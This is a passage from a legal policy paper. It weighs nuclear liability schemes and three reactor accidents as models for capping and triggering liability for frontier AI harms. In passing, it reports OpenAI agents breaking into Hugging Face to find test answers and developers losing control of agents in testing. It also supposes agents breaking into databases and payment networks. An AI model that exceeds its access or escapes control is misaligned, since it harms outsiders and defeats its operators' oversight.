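Growth under the new Act will be hard to interpret because the Act also ended the state monopoly. There is also little growth to measure yet. The government published draft rules only in August 2026, and India has about 8.8 gigawatts of nuclear capacity against a target of 100 by 2047 (Sahdev and Das, 2026, *India opened the reactor, not the fuel*).

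### The same test for AI

Reactor builders said they could not go ahead without a liability cap, but frontier AI developers have raised billions of dollars without one. OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, and Anthropic raised $13 billion that September. These funding rounds are more persuasive than testimony about intentions, because investors have committed their own money. A legislature that offered a cap to persuade companies to develop AI would be giving them an incentive to do what they are already doing.

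One reply is that investors have not yet taken the risk seriously. Searing's first position in 1955 gives this some support, since he was relaxed about liability while the danger was years away, and his company balked only at loading the fuel. The comparison is imperfect because millions of people already use frontier models. But no court has yet ordered a developer to pay for a catastrophic accident, and a $20 billion judgment might make investors and lenders less willing to accept the risk.

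Such a judgment would probably not deter every developer equally. A start-up that works only on AI has little else to lose, while a company like Google or Microsoft has large profitable businesses that a judgment could reach. The larger company's position is closer to General Electric's in 1956, and it is more likely to hold back a model or ask for protection.

The other reply is that deployers may hold back even when developers are willing to sell. A hospital whose insurer excludes harm from AI, for example, may decide not to use it. CSIS argued in its 2026 report on insurers' retreat from AI that this could slow adoption. Like the pump makers of 1975, such deployers stand to gain little from the technology and could lose a lot.

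A cap on the developer's liability would still leave the hospital uninsured. Channeling would help the hospital by making the developer liable for the harm, and so would requiring the developer's insurance to cover its customers. Either measure would increase what the developer owes, and the developer might reasonably ask for a cap in return. Japan's utilities accepted the same kind of concentrated liability without a cap, though they could expect government help.

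Better evidence that AI developers need a liability cap would resemble the cancellation clause in Duke's proposed supply contract. For example, deployers might insist on the right to cancel if their insurance lapsed, lenders might refuse to finance a developer without a limit on its liability, or a developer might keep a useful model off the market because it could not insure it. Until such evidence appears, necessity is a poor reason to cap AI liability. Trout makes the better argument for a cap, which is that developers would accept strict liability and carry insurance well beyond what they could pay themselves.

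## How nuclear liability schemes performed after three accidents

The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 show what happens when people seek compensation for nuclear damage. The American scheme easily paid most claims from Three Mile Island, largely because the damage was small. The Soviet Union had no liability scheme. Japan had one of the world's strictest liability rules but very little funding for claims, so its government had to create a second scheme within months of the accident.

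### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, a cooling-water pump stopped at the newer of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Someone had closed the valves for the backup pumps without the operators knowing, and a relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape until the core was exposed, according to *The Price-Anderson Act and the Three Mile Island Accident* (2013), a presentation by Winston & Strawn, a law firm with nuclear clients. Little radiation escaped the site. The governor told people within ten miles to stay indoors, then advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and nearly 200,000 people left.

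The plant's insurers had $140 million of private coverage available. Omnibus coverage let them pay before anyone knew whether the owner, its staff or a valve maker was to blame. According to the NRC, coverage was available by the time the governor advised families to leave. Adjusters advanced evacuees money for living expenses and asked them to return whatever they did not spend. People sent back several thousand dollars. About 3,000 claimants from the five-mile zone received a total of $1.4 million for living expenses and lost wages.

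Other claims took longer. Residents and businesses within 25 miles filed a class action within weeks, and Winston & Strawn list the payments that followed:

- **September 1981:** $20 million for economic harm and $5 million for a public health fund. Most businesses received two weeks of gross profits, while those nearest the plant relied on expert appraisals.
- **February 1983:** $2.35 million for evacuation costs and lost wages, shared among 10,993 claimants, or about $214 each.
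- **February 1984:** $250,000 to Pennsylvania and $235,000 to nearby municipalities.
- **1985:** $14.25 million to 280 people for bodily injury and emotional distress, or about $51,000 each.

Insurers paid about $71 million for the Three Mile Island accident, roughly half of the primary layer. Legal expenses accounted for $29 million of that, compared with $34 million in class action settlements. According to the Congressional Research Service, no other American nuclear accident has produced as many claims. The insurance pools paid $151 million on all claims in the first 43 years of the Price-Anderson Act, according to the American Nuclear Society.

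Cleaning up the reactor cost $975 million, almost 14 times what the insurers spent on the public's claims. Property insurance paid $300 million and electricity customers about $125 million, and shareholders bore most of the rest. This supports Chief Justice Burger's argument, made a year before the accident, that a utility would probably suffer the largest losses from its own accident. The argument transfers poorly to AI because a model, unlike a reactor that melts down, may still work perfectly after damaging other people's systems.

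The Three Mile Island health claims went badly for almost everyone involved. The NRC declined to declare the accident an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the defendants kept their usual defenses. More than 2,000 people claimed personal injury. In 1995 a federal appeals court was still deciding what standard of care the plant's operators had owed the claimants (Scirica 1995, *In Re: TMI*). The trial judge, Sylvia Rambo, scheduled ten test cases for June 1996. She noted that the litigation had been on the court's docket a decade longer than all but one other case (Rambo 1996, *In Re TMI Litigation Consolidated Proceedings*).

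Those trials never took place. In early 1996 Rambo excluded most of the plaintiffs' scientific evidence as unreliable, including nearly all the testimony about how much radiation they had received. Judge McKee recounts in the 1999 appeal that the defendants then argued that no plaintiff could prove the accident had caused an illness without that evidence. The appeals court upheld judgment against the ten test plaintiffs. The others argued in a later appeal, before Judge Nygaard, that the trial court should not have ruled against them too. The litigation ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident.

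Winston & Strawn conclude that the scheme worked as intended, which is fair for evacuation costs. The health plaintiffs may have deserved to lose, since the releases were small, but the courts took 17 years to rule most of their evidence inadmissible. The plaintiffs would not have had to argue over fault if an extraordinary occurrence had been declared, but they lost on causation.

### Chernobyl

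The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl plant, in what is now Ukraine. It had no law assigning liability for a nuclear accident and had not joined the Paris or Vienna conventions. When a reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, there was no insurer or separately funded operator to pay claims.

After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, the Soviet state moved about 115,000 people out that year and some 220,000 more later. It paid for their rehousing and benefits from its budget, as it would have after an earthquake. In 1991 Ukraine, Belarus and Russia passed laws that entitled victims and cleanup workers to pensions, medical care and other help. The Soviet Union dissolved by the end of that year, and the three countries had to take over the costs.

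Chernobyl placed a heavy burden on public budgets. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, reported in 2005 that Belarus had spent 22.3 percent of its national budget on Chernobyl in 1991 and more than $13 billion between 1991 and 2003. About seven million people across the three countries were receiving benefits or entitled to them. Not everyone entitled to payment received it. Anatoly Burdov, a cleanup worker, won compensation in Russian courts but could not make the authorities pay it. In 2002 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights and awarded him €3,000 for the distress.

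The Soviet Union paid nothing to foreign victims of Chernobyl. Fallout contaminated reindeer in Sweden and Norway and pasture across much of Europe, and some British sheep farms stayed under restrictions until 2012. Several governments compensated their own farmers. Sweden, West Germany and Britain reserved the right to claim against the Soviet Union, but none of them made a claim.

Joining a convention would not necessarily have helped those farmers. The Paris Convention covered mostly Western European countries, the Vienna Convention covered a scattering of others, and neither gave rights to victims in the other's territory. Governments repaired this in stages:

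1. A Joint Protocol in 1988 let victims in a country that had joined one convention claim under the other, provided both countries had also joined the protocol.
2. A 1997 protocol raised the Vienna Convention's minimum for operator liability from $5 million, at the gold value of the dollar in 1963, to about $400 million. It also broadened the kinds of damage covered and gave people 30 years to claim for injury.
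3. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, also of 1997, added a fund to which member countries contribute after an accident. It took effect only in April 2015. For an accident in the United States, it would currently add up to about $57 million, according to the NRC.
4. Amendments to the Paris Convention, agreed in 2004 and in force since 2022, raised its minimum to €700 million.

These reforms gave more foreign victims a defendant to sue and a court to hear the case. The compensation available remained small compared with the cost of the disaster, which was $13 billion over 13 years for one country. The slow ratifications suggest that governments are reluctant to promise money across borders in advance.

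### Fukushima

The earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011 led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant run by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Japan's 1961 compensation law made TEPCO strictly liable, without limit, and shielded everyone else from liability. The law excused operators after "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character", but the government concluded that even a magnitude 9 earthquake did not qualify, and TEPCO accepted responsibility for compensation.

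Japanese law required financial security of just ¥120 billion per site, or $750 million at 160 yen to the dollar. Private insurance excluded earthquakes, so the money had to come from the operator's indemnity contract with the state. TEPCO has received ¥188.9 billion under such contracts, according to its *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). The sum exceeds ¥120 billion probably because the government also ordered an evacuation around a second TEPCO plant nearby.

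By July 31, 2026, TEPCO had paid about ¥11.74 trillion ($73 billion at the same exchange rate) in compensation. The security required for the site would have covered about 1 percent of that. The total and the following breakdown of agreed claims come from a regular status report by TEPCO (東京電力), *福島復興本社における賠償・環境再生・復興推進等に関する取り組み状況* (2026).

| Type of loss | Agreed by the end of July 2026 |
|---|---|
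| Decontamination and storage of contaminated material | ¥3.77 trillion |
| Shipping restrictions and lost sales from consumers' fear of contamination | ¥2.16 trillion |
| Lost or devalued property | ¥1.51 trillion |
| Mental anguish | ¥1.34 trillion |
| Other losses, including earnings, housing and voluntary evacuation | ¥2.95 trillion |

Much of this was economic loss to people and businesses with no physical injury. A farmer whose rice was safe could claim because shoppers avoided it.

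The total TEPCO expected to pay also kept rising, from ¥1.01 trillion in October 2011 to ¥13.76 trillion in March 2026, partly because the later figure includes decontamination and new kinds of claim. The Japan Times (2018) reported that payouts had officially ended in March 2018, with more than ¥8 trillion paid. TEPCO has since paid over ¥3 trillion more.

**Where the money came from.** TEPCO could not have paid such sums from its own resources. In 2011 the government set up a compensation body, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation, to keep the company solvent and victims paid. Money passes through it in four steps:

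1. The state gives the body special bonds that it can exchange for cash, up to a limit of ¥15.4 trillion.
2. When TEPCO is about to run short, it asks the body for a grant. It made its 172nd request for the grant it received in August 2026.
3. The body cashes enough bonds to pay the grant, and the state borrows from banks to honor them.
4. The body repays the state from levies on nuclear utilities, extra levies on TEPCO, state funds for storing contaminated soil and, eventually, the sale of its TEPCO shares.

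Japan's nuclear utilities owe ¥194.6 billion a year in ordinary levies. TEPCO pays ¥67.5 billion, and companies that had nothing to do with the accident pay the other ¥127.1 billion. The arrangement resembles the American retrospective premium, except that Japan imposed it after the disaster. The other utilities therefore had no warning of the charge when they decided to build, and no financial reason to worry about TEPCO's sea defenses before the accident.

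Japan's Board of Audit calculated in November 2026 that the state would finish recovering its money in fiscal year 2050 if everything went to plan, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). The plan assumes that the body will sell its TEPCO shares at an average of ¥1,500, but they averaged ¥614.9 in fiscal 2025. If the share price and TEPCO's extra levy stay at their fiscal 2025 levels, repayment will last until 2065.

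TEPCO's extra levy depends on how well the company is doing. It was zero for fiscal 2022, when high fuel prices pushed the company into loss, and ¥230 billion the following year. Even under the official plan, TEPCO's own levies would supply only about ¥5.1 trillion, a third of the ¥15.4 trillion that the auditors assume the state must recover. The auditors' forecasts also leave out the state's interest payments, which would reach about ¥102 billion a year at March 2026 rates.

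TEPCO began provisional payments in spring 2011, offering ¥1 million to each evacuated household of more than one person. A government committee issued compensation guidelines that August, and full payments began in October, according to 東京電力's *原子力損害賠償のお支払い状況等* (2026). The guidelines set standard amounts for common losses, such as ¥100,000 a month for an evacuee's distress. A family could prove its old address and departure date far more easily than a radiation injury. Compensation for houses and land did not start until March 2013.

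An error in a standard compensation amount can affect everyone who receives it. After evacuees won higher damages in court, the committee expanded the guidelines in December 2022, more than 11 years after the accident. TEPCO estimated that it owed more money to about 1.48 million people. By March 2026, it had paid ¥348 billion to 1.37 million of them but had been unable to send claim forms to about 60,000 others, many of whom it could not trace.

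People who disputed an offer could go to a free public mediation center instead of a court. By the end of July 2026, the center had resolved 31,686 of 32,426 cases, about 79 percent of them by full settlement. The settlements totaled about ¥367 billion, or about 3 percent of the money. Most of the rest paid for decontamination and for claims made directly to TEPCO.

More than 12,000 people have sued TEPCO and the government over the Fukushima accident in dozens of cases, according to *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026). Most of the dispute is over whether the standard compensation amounts are adequate and whether the state should share liability. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable, because the accident might have happened even if regulators had ordered better defenses. Lower courts have followed that ruling.

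In September 2026 an Osaka court awarded about ¥90 million to 103 of 221 plaintiffs, who had together sought ¥2.9 billion. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reports that the court held TEPCO liable regardless of negligence and rejected the claim against the state. In October a higher court in Sendai also ordered TEPCO to pay in a suit by residents of Namie, a town near the Fukushima plant, according to 财新网's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026). Over 22,600 people were still living away from home in May 2026.

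TEPCO's shareholders sued its former executives for failing to prevent the Fukushima disaster, and in 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company ¥13 trillion. The Tokyo High Court overturned that ruling on June 6, 2025, finding that they could not reasonably have predicted so large a tsunami. The four could never have paid that much, but a judgment against them might have made other executives more careful.

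The suppliers of the Fukushima reactors paid nothing to victims. About 4,000 people sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi in Tokyo in 2014, and the court dismissed the case because the law channels liability to the operator. Another group sued General Electric in Massachusetts, where Japanese channeling did not automatically bind the court. American judges dismissed that case too, because they found that Japan offered an adequate way to obtain compensation. A frontier developer with customers and assets abroad could not count on foreign courts to be as accommodating of an American liability cap.

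### What worked and what did not

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable party | Owners and operators, with suppliers under the same cover | No special rule; the state owned the plant | TEPCO alone |
| Limit on liability | $560 million | None set | None |
| Cover that paid first | $140 million of private insurance | None | ¥120 billion per site |
| Who paid victims | Private insurers | Soviet state, then its successors | TEPCO, almost entirely with state advances |
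| Amount | About $71 million, including legal costs | No reliable total; over $13 billion by Belarus alone, 1991–2003 | ¥11.74 trillion by July 2026 |
| First money | Within days | State relief from 1986, with statutory benefits from 1991 | Provisional payments within two months |
| Main dispute | Radiation dose and illness | Unpaid benefits and foreign losses | Standard amounts and the state's share of blame |

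Having a known defendant helped claimants in the United States and Japan, the two countries that had one. Families who left their homes near Three Mile Island and Fukushima could claim compensation without first working out which company's equipment had failed. Early payments also worked and cost little. The first advances at Three Mile Island were about 2 percent of the final bill, and Japan's provisional payments of ¥156 billion were little more than 1 percent of what TEPCO has paid so far.

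Standard rules made it possible to handle millions of claims, though Japan needed both mediation and the courts to correct those rules. They suit losses that anyone can verify from an address or a set of accounts. Generous insurance and a known defendant helped little at Three Mile Island, because the plaintiffs had to show that a small exposure had made a particular person ill. A company that cannot tell whether an AI agent or an ordinary software fault destroyed its data would have the same difficulty proving the cause.

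The cover was too small in Japan, and it might be too small in the United States. If an American accident caused $73 billion of compensable damage, the present $16.3 billion cap would legally entitle victims to about 22 percent of it. Excluding decontamination, Fukushima cost about $50 billion, three times the American cap.

Three accidents are too few to support firm conclusions, especially since they happened under very different legal systems. Three Mile Island is the only serious test of the Price-Anderson Act, and it tested only the primary layer of insurance, not the industry pool or the cap. The Act handled that $71 million loss, but nobody knows whether it would handle a $10 billion one.

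Fukushima is stronger evidence about unlimited liability because it tested that rule with a loss far beyond the operator's means. Unlimited liability provided almost no immediate money and did not lead TEPCO to build adequate defenses. But it preserved a claim on the company's future earnings, which a cap of ¥120 billion would have eliminated. That claim has value because millions of households will still be buying electricity in 2050. A government that rescued a frontier developer on the same terms would be betting that the company would still have customers decades later, even though the disaster might have driven them to competitors.

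## Defining the incident that brings the scheme into force

A special liability scheme changes what victims can claim and whom they can sue, so the law needs a trigger, which is a definition of the accidents the scheme covers. Under Trout's proposal, someone harmed in a covered event could sue an insured defendant who is strictly liable. In return, they could not sue anyone else or recover damages above the cap.

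If the trigger is too wide, the scheme will cover people who are better off under ordinary law. Suppose a clinic turns off a medical model's safety checks and a patient is hurt. Ordinarily the patient can sue the clinic and need only show that someone switched off the checks. If the scheme covered every injury involving a frontier model, the patient would have to sue the developer and prove how the model behaved, and the careless clinic would owe nothing. If the trigger is too narrow, victims of a serious accident will have to prove negligence and won't be able to draw on the money set aside for them.

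American nuclear law has two triggers. The insurance and the cap apply to any "nuclear incident", which U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-197* (1975) defines as any occurrence that causes injury, illness, death or property damage, with no minimum size. The rules that make a claim easier to prove apply only to an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a category limited to the worst accidents. Companies are therefore protected even in smaller accidents, where victims must prove their claims without the easier rules. An AI scheme could use two triggers without this imbalance.

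### The two-part nuclear test

The NRC declares an extraordinary nuclear occurrence only if the event passes both parts of a test that its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in 1968, now in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*:

1. **Substantial release.** Someone offsite received, or could have received, a radiation dose above a set level, such as 20 rems to the whole body or 30 to the thyroid. (Natural sources give an American about 0.3 rem a year.) Heavy contamination of 100 square meters of offsite property also counts.
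2. **Substantial damage.** Any one of three findings is enough: five people offsite die or enter hospital within 30 days with clinical signs of injury from the material; one person loses $2.5 million, or everyone together loses $5 million; or at least 50 people lose $5,000 each and the total reaches $1 million.

If the NRC has asked the public for information about an event and does not decide within 90 days whether it was an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, the event is treated as not being one, unless the NRC extends the deadline.

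A declaration removes several defenses that the U.S. Congress listed in 1966. Defendants cannot argue that they took proper care or that the victim's conduct contributed to the harm. Charities and public bodies lose their immunity. Under the 1966 terms, defendants also could not object that a claim was late if the victim sued within three years of discovering the injury and within ten years of the accident.

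### Why Three Mile Island did not qualify

In April 1980, nearly 13 months after the accident, the NRC ruled that the Three Mile Island accident did not meet the first part of the test. Its staff had estimated the dose to an imaginary person who constantly moved to wherever the radiation was highest, and even that dose was below the threshold. The highest dose to a real person was probably about 75 millirems, less than half a percent of the whole-body threshold (NRC, 1980). Lawyers for local residents replied that a child kept downwind at the plant boundary through 43 days of iodine releases could have reached the thyroid threshold. The commissioners rejected that scenario as unrealistic.

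The commissioners made no finding on damage. Insurers had already paid for most of the evacuation, but nobody could put a figure on lost business, falling house prices and mental suffering until the courts had ruled. The commissioners also doubted that Congress had meant to count losses not caused by a substantial release. Insurers eventually spent about $71 million, 14 times the $5 million threshold, so the accident would probably have passed the second part of the test.

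The victims could not use the easier route because their losses came mostly from precautions and fear. The NRC acknowledged that a worse accident could force a widespread evacuation and still release little radiation. AI incidents could easily follow this pattern. If a developer warned that a runaway agent might have entered a payment network, banks might shut down for two days and then find nothing. A test that required a proven intrusion would exclude the banks' losses.

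The consumer group Public Citizen petitioned the NRC in July 1979 to loosen the criteria. The NRC proposed three alternatives in 1985, one of which dropped the separate finding on damage, and withdrew all of them in October 2000. The NRC's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000) reasoned that the statute requires both findings and that experts could now estimate damage quickly enough. Industry commenters had warned that a lower threshold would raise premiums, and that ordinary tort law could handle unexceptional accidents. Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) objected that residents had waited two decades for an answer.

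The dollar thresholds have not changed since 1968, when $5 million was worth more than $40 million in today's money. Inflation makes the damage test easier to meet each year but leaves the radiation test unchanged.

### Certifying a terrorist attack

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 lets a political appointee decide whether an attack qualifies. The US government reimburses insurers for part of their losses only if the Treasury Secretary certifies the attack as an act of terrorism, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. Courts cannot review that decision. To qualify, the attack must be violent or dangerous, cause damage in the United States (with a few exceptions for damage abroad), and be part of an effort to coerce the public or the government. Insured losses must also exceed $5 million.

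No Treasury Secretary has ever certified an attack, and the program has never made a payment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 came closest. It caused about $2.5 million in property and casualty losses, according to a state estimate in Risk & Insurance's *Boston Bombing*, so it probably fell below the floor for certification. The Treasury never explained why it did not certify the attack, and it remained unclear whether the reason was the size of the losses or the attackers' intent, according to Insurance Journal's *A Look Back at Boston Marathon Bombing Insurance Claims* (2023).

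The Treasury's silence hurt businesses with and without terrorism cover. Those with it could not claim, because their policies typically required certification. Those without it risked losing their ordinary cover if the Treasury did certify, since standard policies generally exclude terrorism, as a risk managers' group complained in a letter quoted by Claims Journal (2023). GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020) reports that insurers said another such silence could leave them unsure which claims to pay and at risk of breaking state law. AI insurance could develop a similar problem if ordinary policies came to exclude declared AI incidents, because a declaration meant to help victims would then cancel cover that some of them already had.

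Congress may set a deadline for certifying an attack. The House Financial Services Committee's *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would give the Secretary 30 days from the start of a review to announce it. The Secretary would then have 90 days to certify the attack or lose the power to do so. The bill would also raise the minimum loss for certification to $10 million from 2029. The House passed it in June 2026 by 373 to 15, but the Senate passed an extension without these changes in September.

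The intent requirement would exclude most AI accidents. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test, and nobody was trying to coerce anyone. Cyber insurance already has this problem. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) acknowledges that the variety of cyber losses complicates the program's use. FDD (2026), a Washington policy institute, argues that terrorism probably accounts for only a fraction of the cyber risk that companies want to insure, and recommends a separate program.

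### Trout's Critical AI Occurrence

A Critical AI Occurrence, meaning a catastrophe or near-catastrophe, would trigger Trout's scheme. He suggests that a legal definition might use the money lost, how the model technically failed, the type of threat, and the people or things affected, but he sets no values for any of these.

A monetary threshold is the only one of these triggers that doesn't depend on how the harm came about, but nobody knows the total loss until late. Engineers could often confirm a technical failure, such as an agent leaving its test environment, from logs within days. But a list of failures written this year will miss the ones that matter in three years.

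A definition that lists threats, such as biological or nuclear weapons, would cover the harms that people most fear but miss a faulty update that a model wrote for hundreds of hospitals. Damage to critical infrastructure is easier to recognize, but the federal government counts 16 sectors as critical, including food and commercial buildings, so this criterion would cover trivial accidents unless the statute added a minimum loss.

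How a statute combines its criteria matters as much as which criteria it picks. The NRC's rules require both a release and damage, so an accident that meets only one criterion, as at Three Mile Island, does not qualify, and claimants lose out. If any single criterion were enough, the Hugging Face breach would qualify as a technical failure even if the company lost very little.

### Damage thresholds in AI safety law

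Lawmakers have already set numerical thresholds for AI catastrophe, though for purposes other than liability. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American frontier AI bills put the threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated would let the government block a model's release only if the risk reached a similar level, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also supports an Illinois bill, SB 3261, which uses a casualty threshold for incident reports.

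| Measure | People harmed | Money | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary nuclear occurrence | 5 killed or hospitalized | $5 million in total | Which defenses a company may use |
| Certified act of terrorism | No minimum | Over $5 million insured | Federal payments to insurers |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | Safety plans and reports |
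| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Safety plans and reports |
| Illinois SB 3261 | 50 or more killed or seriously injured | — | Safety plans and reports |
| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 killed or injured | $1 billion | Power to block a release |

None of the four AI measures compensates anyone, and their figures would be a poor trigger for a compensation scheme. The figures identify dangers that a developer should plan for or a regulator may stop, and it makes sense to reserve those burdens for very large dangers. But victims need an easier way to claim after much smaller accidents. A $900 million accident would fall below a $1 billion trigger, although it would cost three times OpenAI's reported insurance. Three Mile Island would have fallen short of that trigger by a factor of 14.

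The definitions also cover few kinds of harm. SB 53 counts property damage or loss from a single incident, and only if the model helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. By contrast, much of the compensation after Fukushima went to people who lost income although nothing they owned was damaged. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, the basis for its draft bill, covers biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and AI-accelerated AI development, according to Quartz (2026). The European Union adds social harms such as large-scale manipulation, which would be far harder to turn into individual claims.

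### Cases that strain any definition

Trout's definition covers near misses because it includes events that "easily could have" caused catastrophe. Near misses are a good reason to investigate and to raise the developer's premium, but they may leave no victims to compensate. The NRC's test counts people who could have been exposed when it measures the release, but it also requires actual or probable damage. A near miss that did some small harm, like the Hugging Face breach, could reasonably bring strict liability for that harm, but it is no reason to stop the victim from suing anyone other than the developer.

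In deliberate misuse, a criminal chooses the harm and uses the model to help cause it. Trout's scheme would probably cover misuse, since his examples of threats are weapons that someone has to decide to build, and the defenses he keeps concern only the claimant's conduct. Covering misuse helps victims because criminals can rarely pay. If it were excluded, someone would have to establish motive before victims received anything, and failure to identify a hacker could delay every claim. A good reason to exclude misuse is that the model may add little to what the criminal could have done alone, but a court can treat that as a question of causation.

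One flaw can also cause many small losses. If a model corrupted the accounts of 20,000 small firms at a cost of $30,000 each, the total would be $600 million, but no single loss would look catastrophic. The nuclear rules treat "one or more related happenings" as a single event, and an AI statute could likewise combine losses caused by the same defect.

Combining losses helps victims reach the trigger but makes them share one cap. Under a $20 billion cap, victims of two related failures costing $15 billion each would receive $20 billion in total if the failures counted as one incident and $30 billion if they counted as two. The NRC faced this question in 1980, when it decided to treat any later releases above normal limits at Three Mile Island as separate incidents. A legislature should settle the rule in advance, because after the losses occur, lawyers will know which answer pays their clients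 more.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) sorts risks by how complex they are and how long a response takes. Nuclear accidents are fairly simple by this measure, because the place and the victims are known even though the effects last for years. The gradual effects of AI on culture, information or the environment are both complex and slow. No dated incident exists to trigger the scheme in such cases, so it should leave them to regulation and ordinary law. Delayed injury from a dated event is easier to handle. If thieves use a model to steal medical records and exploit them four years later, the theft can be the trigger, and the time to sue can run from discovery.

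The parties may dispute the model's role in the harm. Instruments can measure a radiation leak, and there is usually only one plant it could have come from. But a company whose database has been erased may be unable to tell what erased it, and the developer may hold the only useful logs. Tran describes European reforms and proposals under which courts presume certain facts against a developer unless it disproves them. The trigger could include a presumption that the model was involved whenever the developer failed to keep or produce its logs. That would be unfair to developers whose models run on other people's computers, since they may never have had the logs.

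### Who decides that the trigger has been met

A fixed loss threshold gives insurers something to price and leaves officials little room for favoritism. It works badly in the first months after an incident, when victims most need to know which rules apply, because early loss estimates can be far too low. TEPCO's estimate of what it would pay for Fukushima rose more than thirteenfold in 14 years. Inflation also erodes the threshold unless the law indexes it, and lawyers will fight hardest over losses close to it.

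Official certification can be quick and settles the matter for every claimant at once, but it has a poor record. The Treasury has never certified an attack, and the NRC declined to certify the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. Officials have reasons to hold back, since certifying an attack can cost the government money, and declaring an AI catastrophe would mean blaming one of the country's most valuable companies. Both American schemes also bar courts from reviewing the decision. The NRC defended this as a way to speed up payment, but it means victims can't challenge a refusal.

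Courts are more independent and can compel a developer to hand over its logs. They are also slow, as the 24 years of litigation over Three Mile Island showed, and two courts might classify the same event differently. A preliminary finding by a single court would take less time. The Price-Anderson Act already uses such a finding for the largest accidents, where a federal court decides whether claims might exceed the cap.

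Under the nuclear procedure, victims lose if the NRC fails to decide in time. This is the procedure's worst feature, and it is easy to change. An AI statute could make strict liability and access to insurance automatic once a court found that losses would probably exceed a modest, indexed figure, perhaps $50 million. The developer could then have 90 days to persuade a technical agency that its model was not involved, with an appeal to the same court. The cap needs no separate declaration, because it affects nobody until claims approach it.

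## Choosing the one party that answers for the harm

Nuclear law can make a reactor's operator answer for every accident because one licensed company runs the plant, on one site, and controls most of what could go wrong there. No single company has that much control over an AI system. Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to handle its accounts. A developer trained the underlying model, a software firm fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular job), and a cloud company supplied the computers. The retailer, as deployer, connected the agent to its payment system, and an employee told it to clear the overdue invoices. The agent then broke into a supplier's database to get some missing details.

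Any of the five might have prevented the break-in, but by different means.

| Party | What it controls | What it usually cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing and built-in safeguards; also monitoring and withdrawal, if it runs the model itself | Which systems a customer connects to the model |
| Fine-tuner | Further training, which can weaken the safeguards | The original training |
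| Cloud host | The computers, and the power to cut off a customer | How the model behaves |
| Deployer | The agent's tasks, tools and passwords, and whether a person approves its actions | Flaws inside the model |
| User | The instructions | The safeguards, unless the user finds a way around them |

American law does not yet settle whether the supplier should sue the retailer or the developer. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. A 2025 California law stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own, but the retailer and the developer can still blame each other.

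### The case for the developer

Economists call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the least-cost avoider, and many would make that party liable. Suppose 1,000 businesses deploy the same model, and their agents together do an average of $100 million of harm to outsiders each year. The developer could prevent $60 million of that harm by spending $20 million a year on better training. The deployers could prevent the same accidents by having someone approve each risky action, but that would cost each of them $40,000 a year, or $40 million in total. The developer's fix costs half as much and reaches every customer, so the developer is the least-cost avoider.

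The economic studies that Trout cites also mostly favor holding the developer liable, but they are theoretical and don't measure what precautions cost. He acknowledges that scholars are unsure whether developer liability would slow the adoption of safer technology or discourage innovation. Deployers can also be the better choice. If almost all the risk came from 50 deployers that let agents move money without approval, those 50 could prevent the same $60 million of harm for only $2 million.

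The argument from knowledge is firmer. According to the state's complaint, as reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If a state with subpoena powers struggles to get that information, a retailer choosing an accounting agent has little chance of getting it.

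The developer's share of control grows as an agent works more autonomously. A retailer that approves every payment can catch a mistake, but one that leaves an agent to work alone overnight makes most of its decisions before the agent starts. Trout cites a proposal to treat AI agents like employees, whose employers must pay for wrongs they commit at work, however carefully they were supervised. Under that analogy, the employer could just as easily be the retailer, which sets the agent's tasks and profits from its work. The case for holding the developer liable therefore needs another premise, which Trout takes from earlier scholarship: developers can better absorb the cost or spread it, for instance by charging every customer slightly more.

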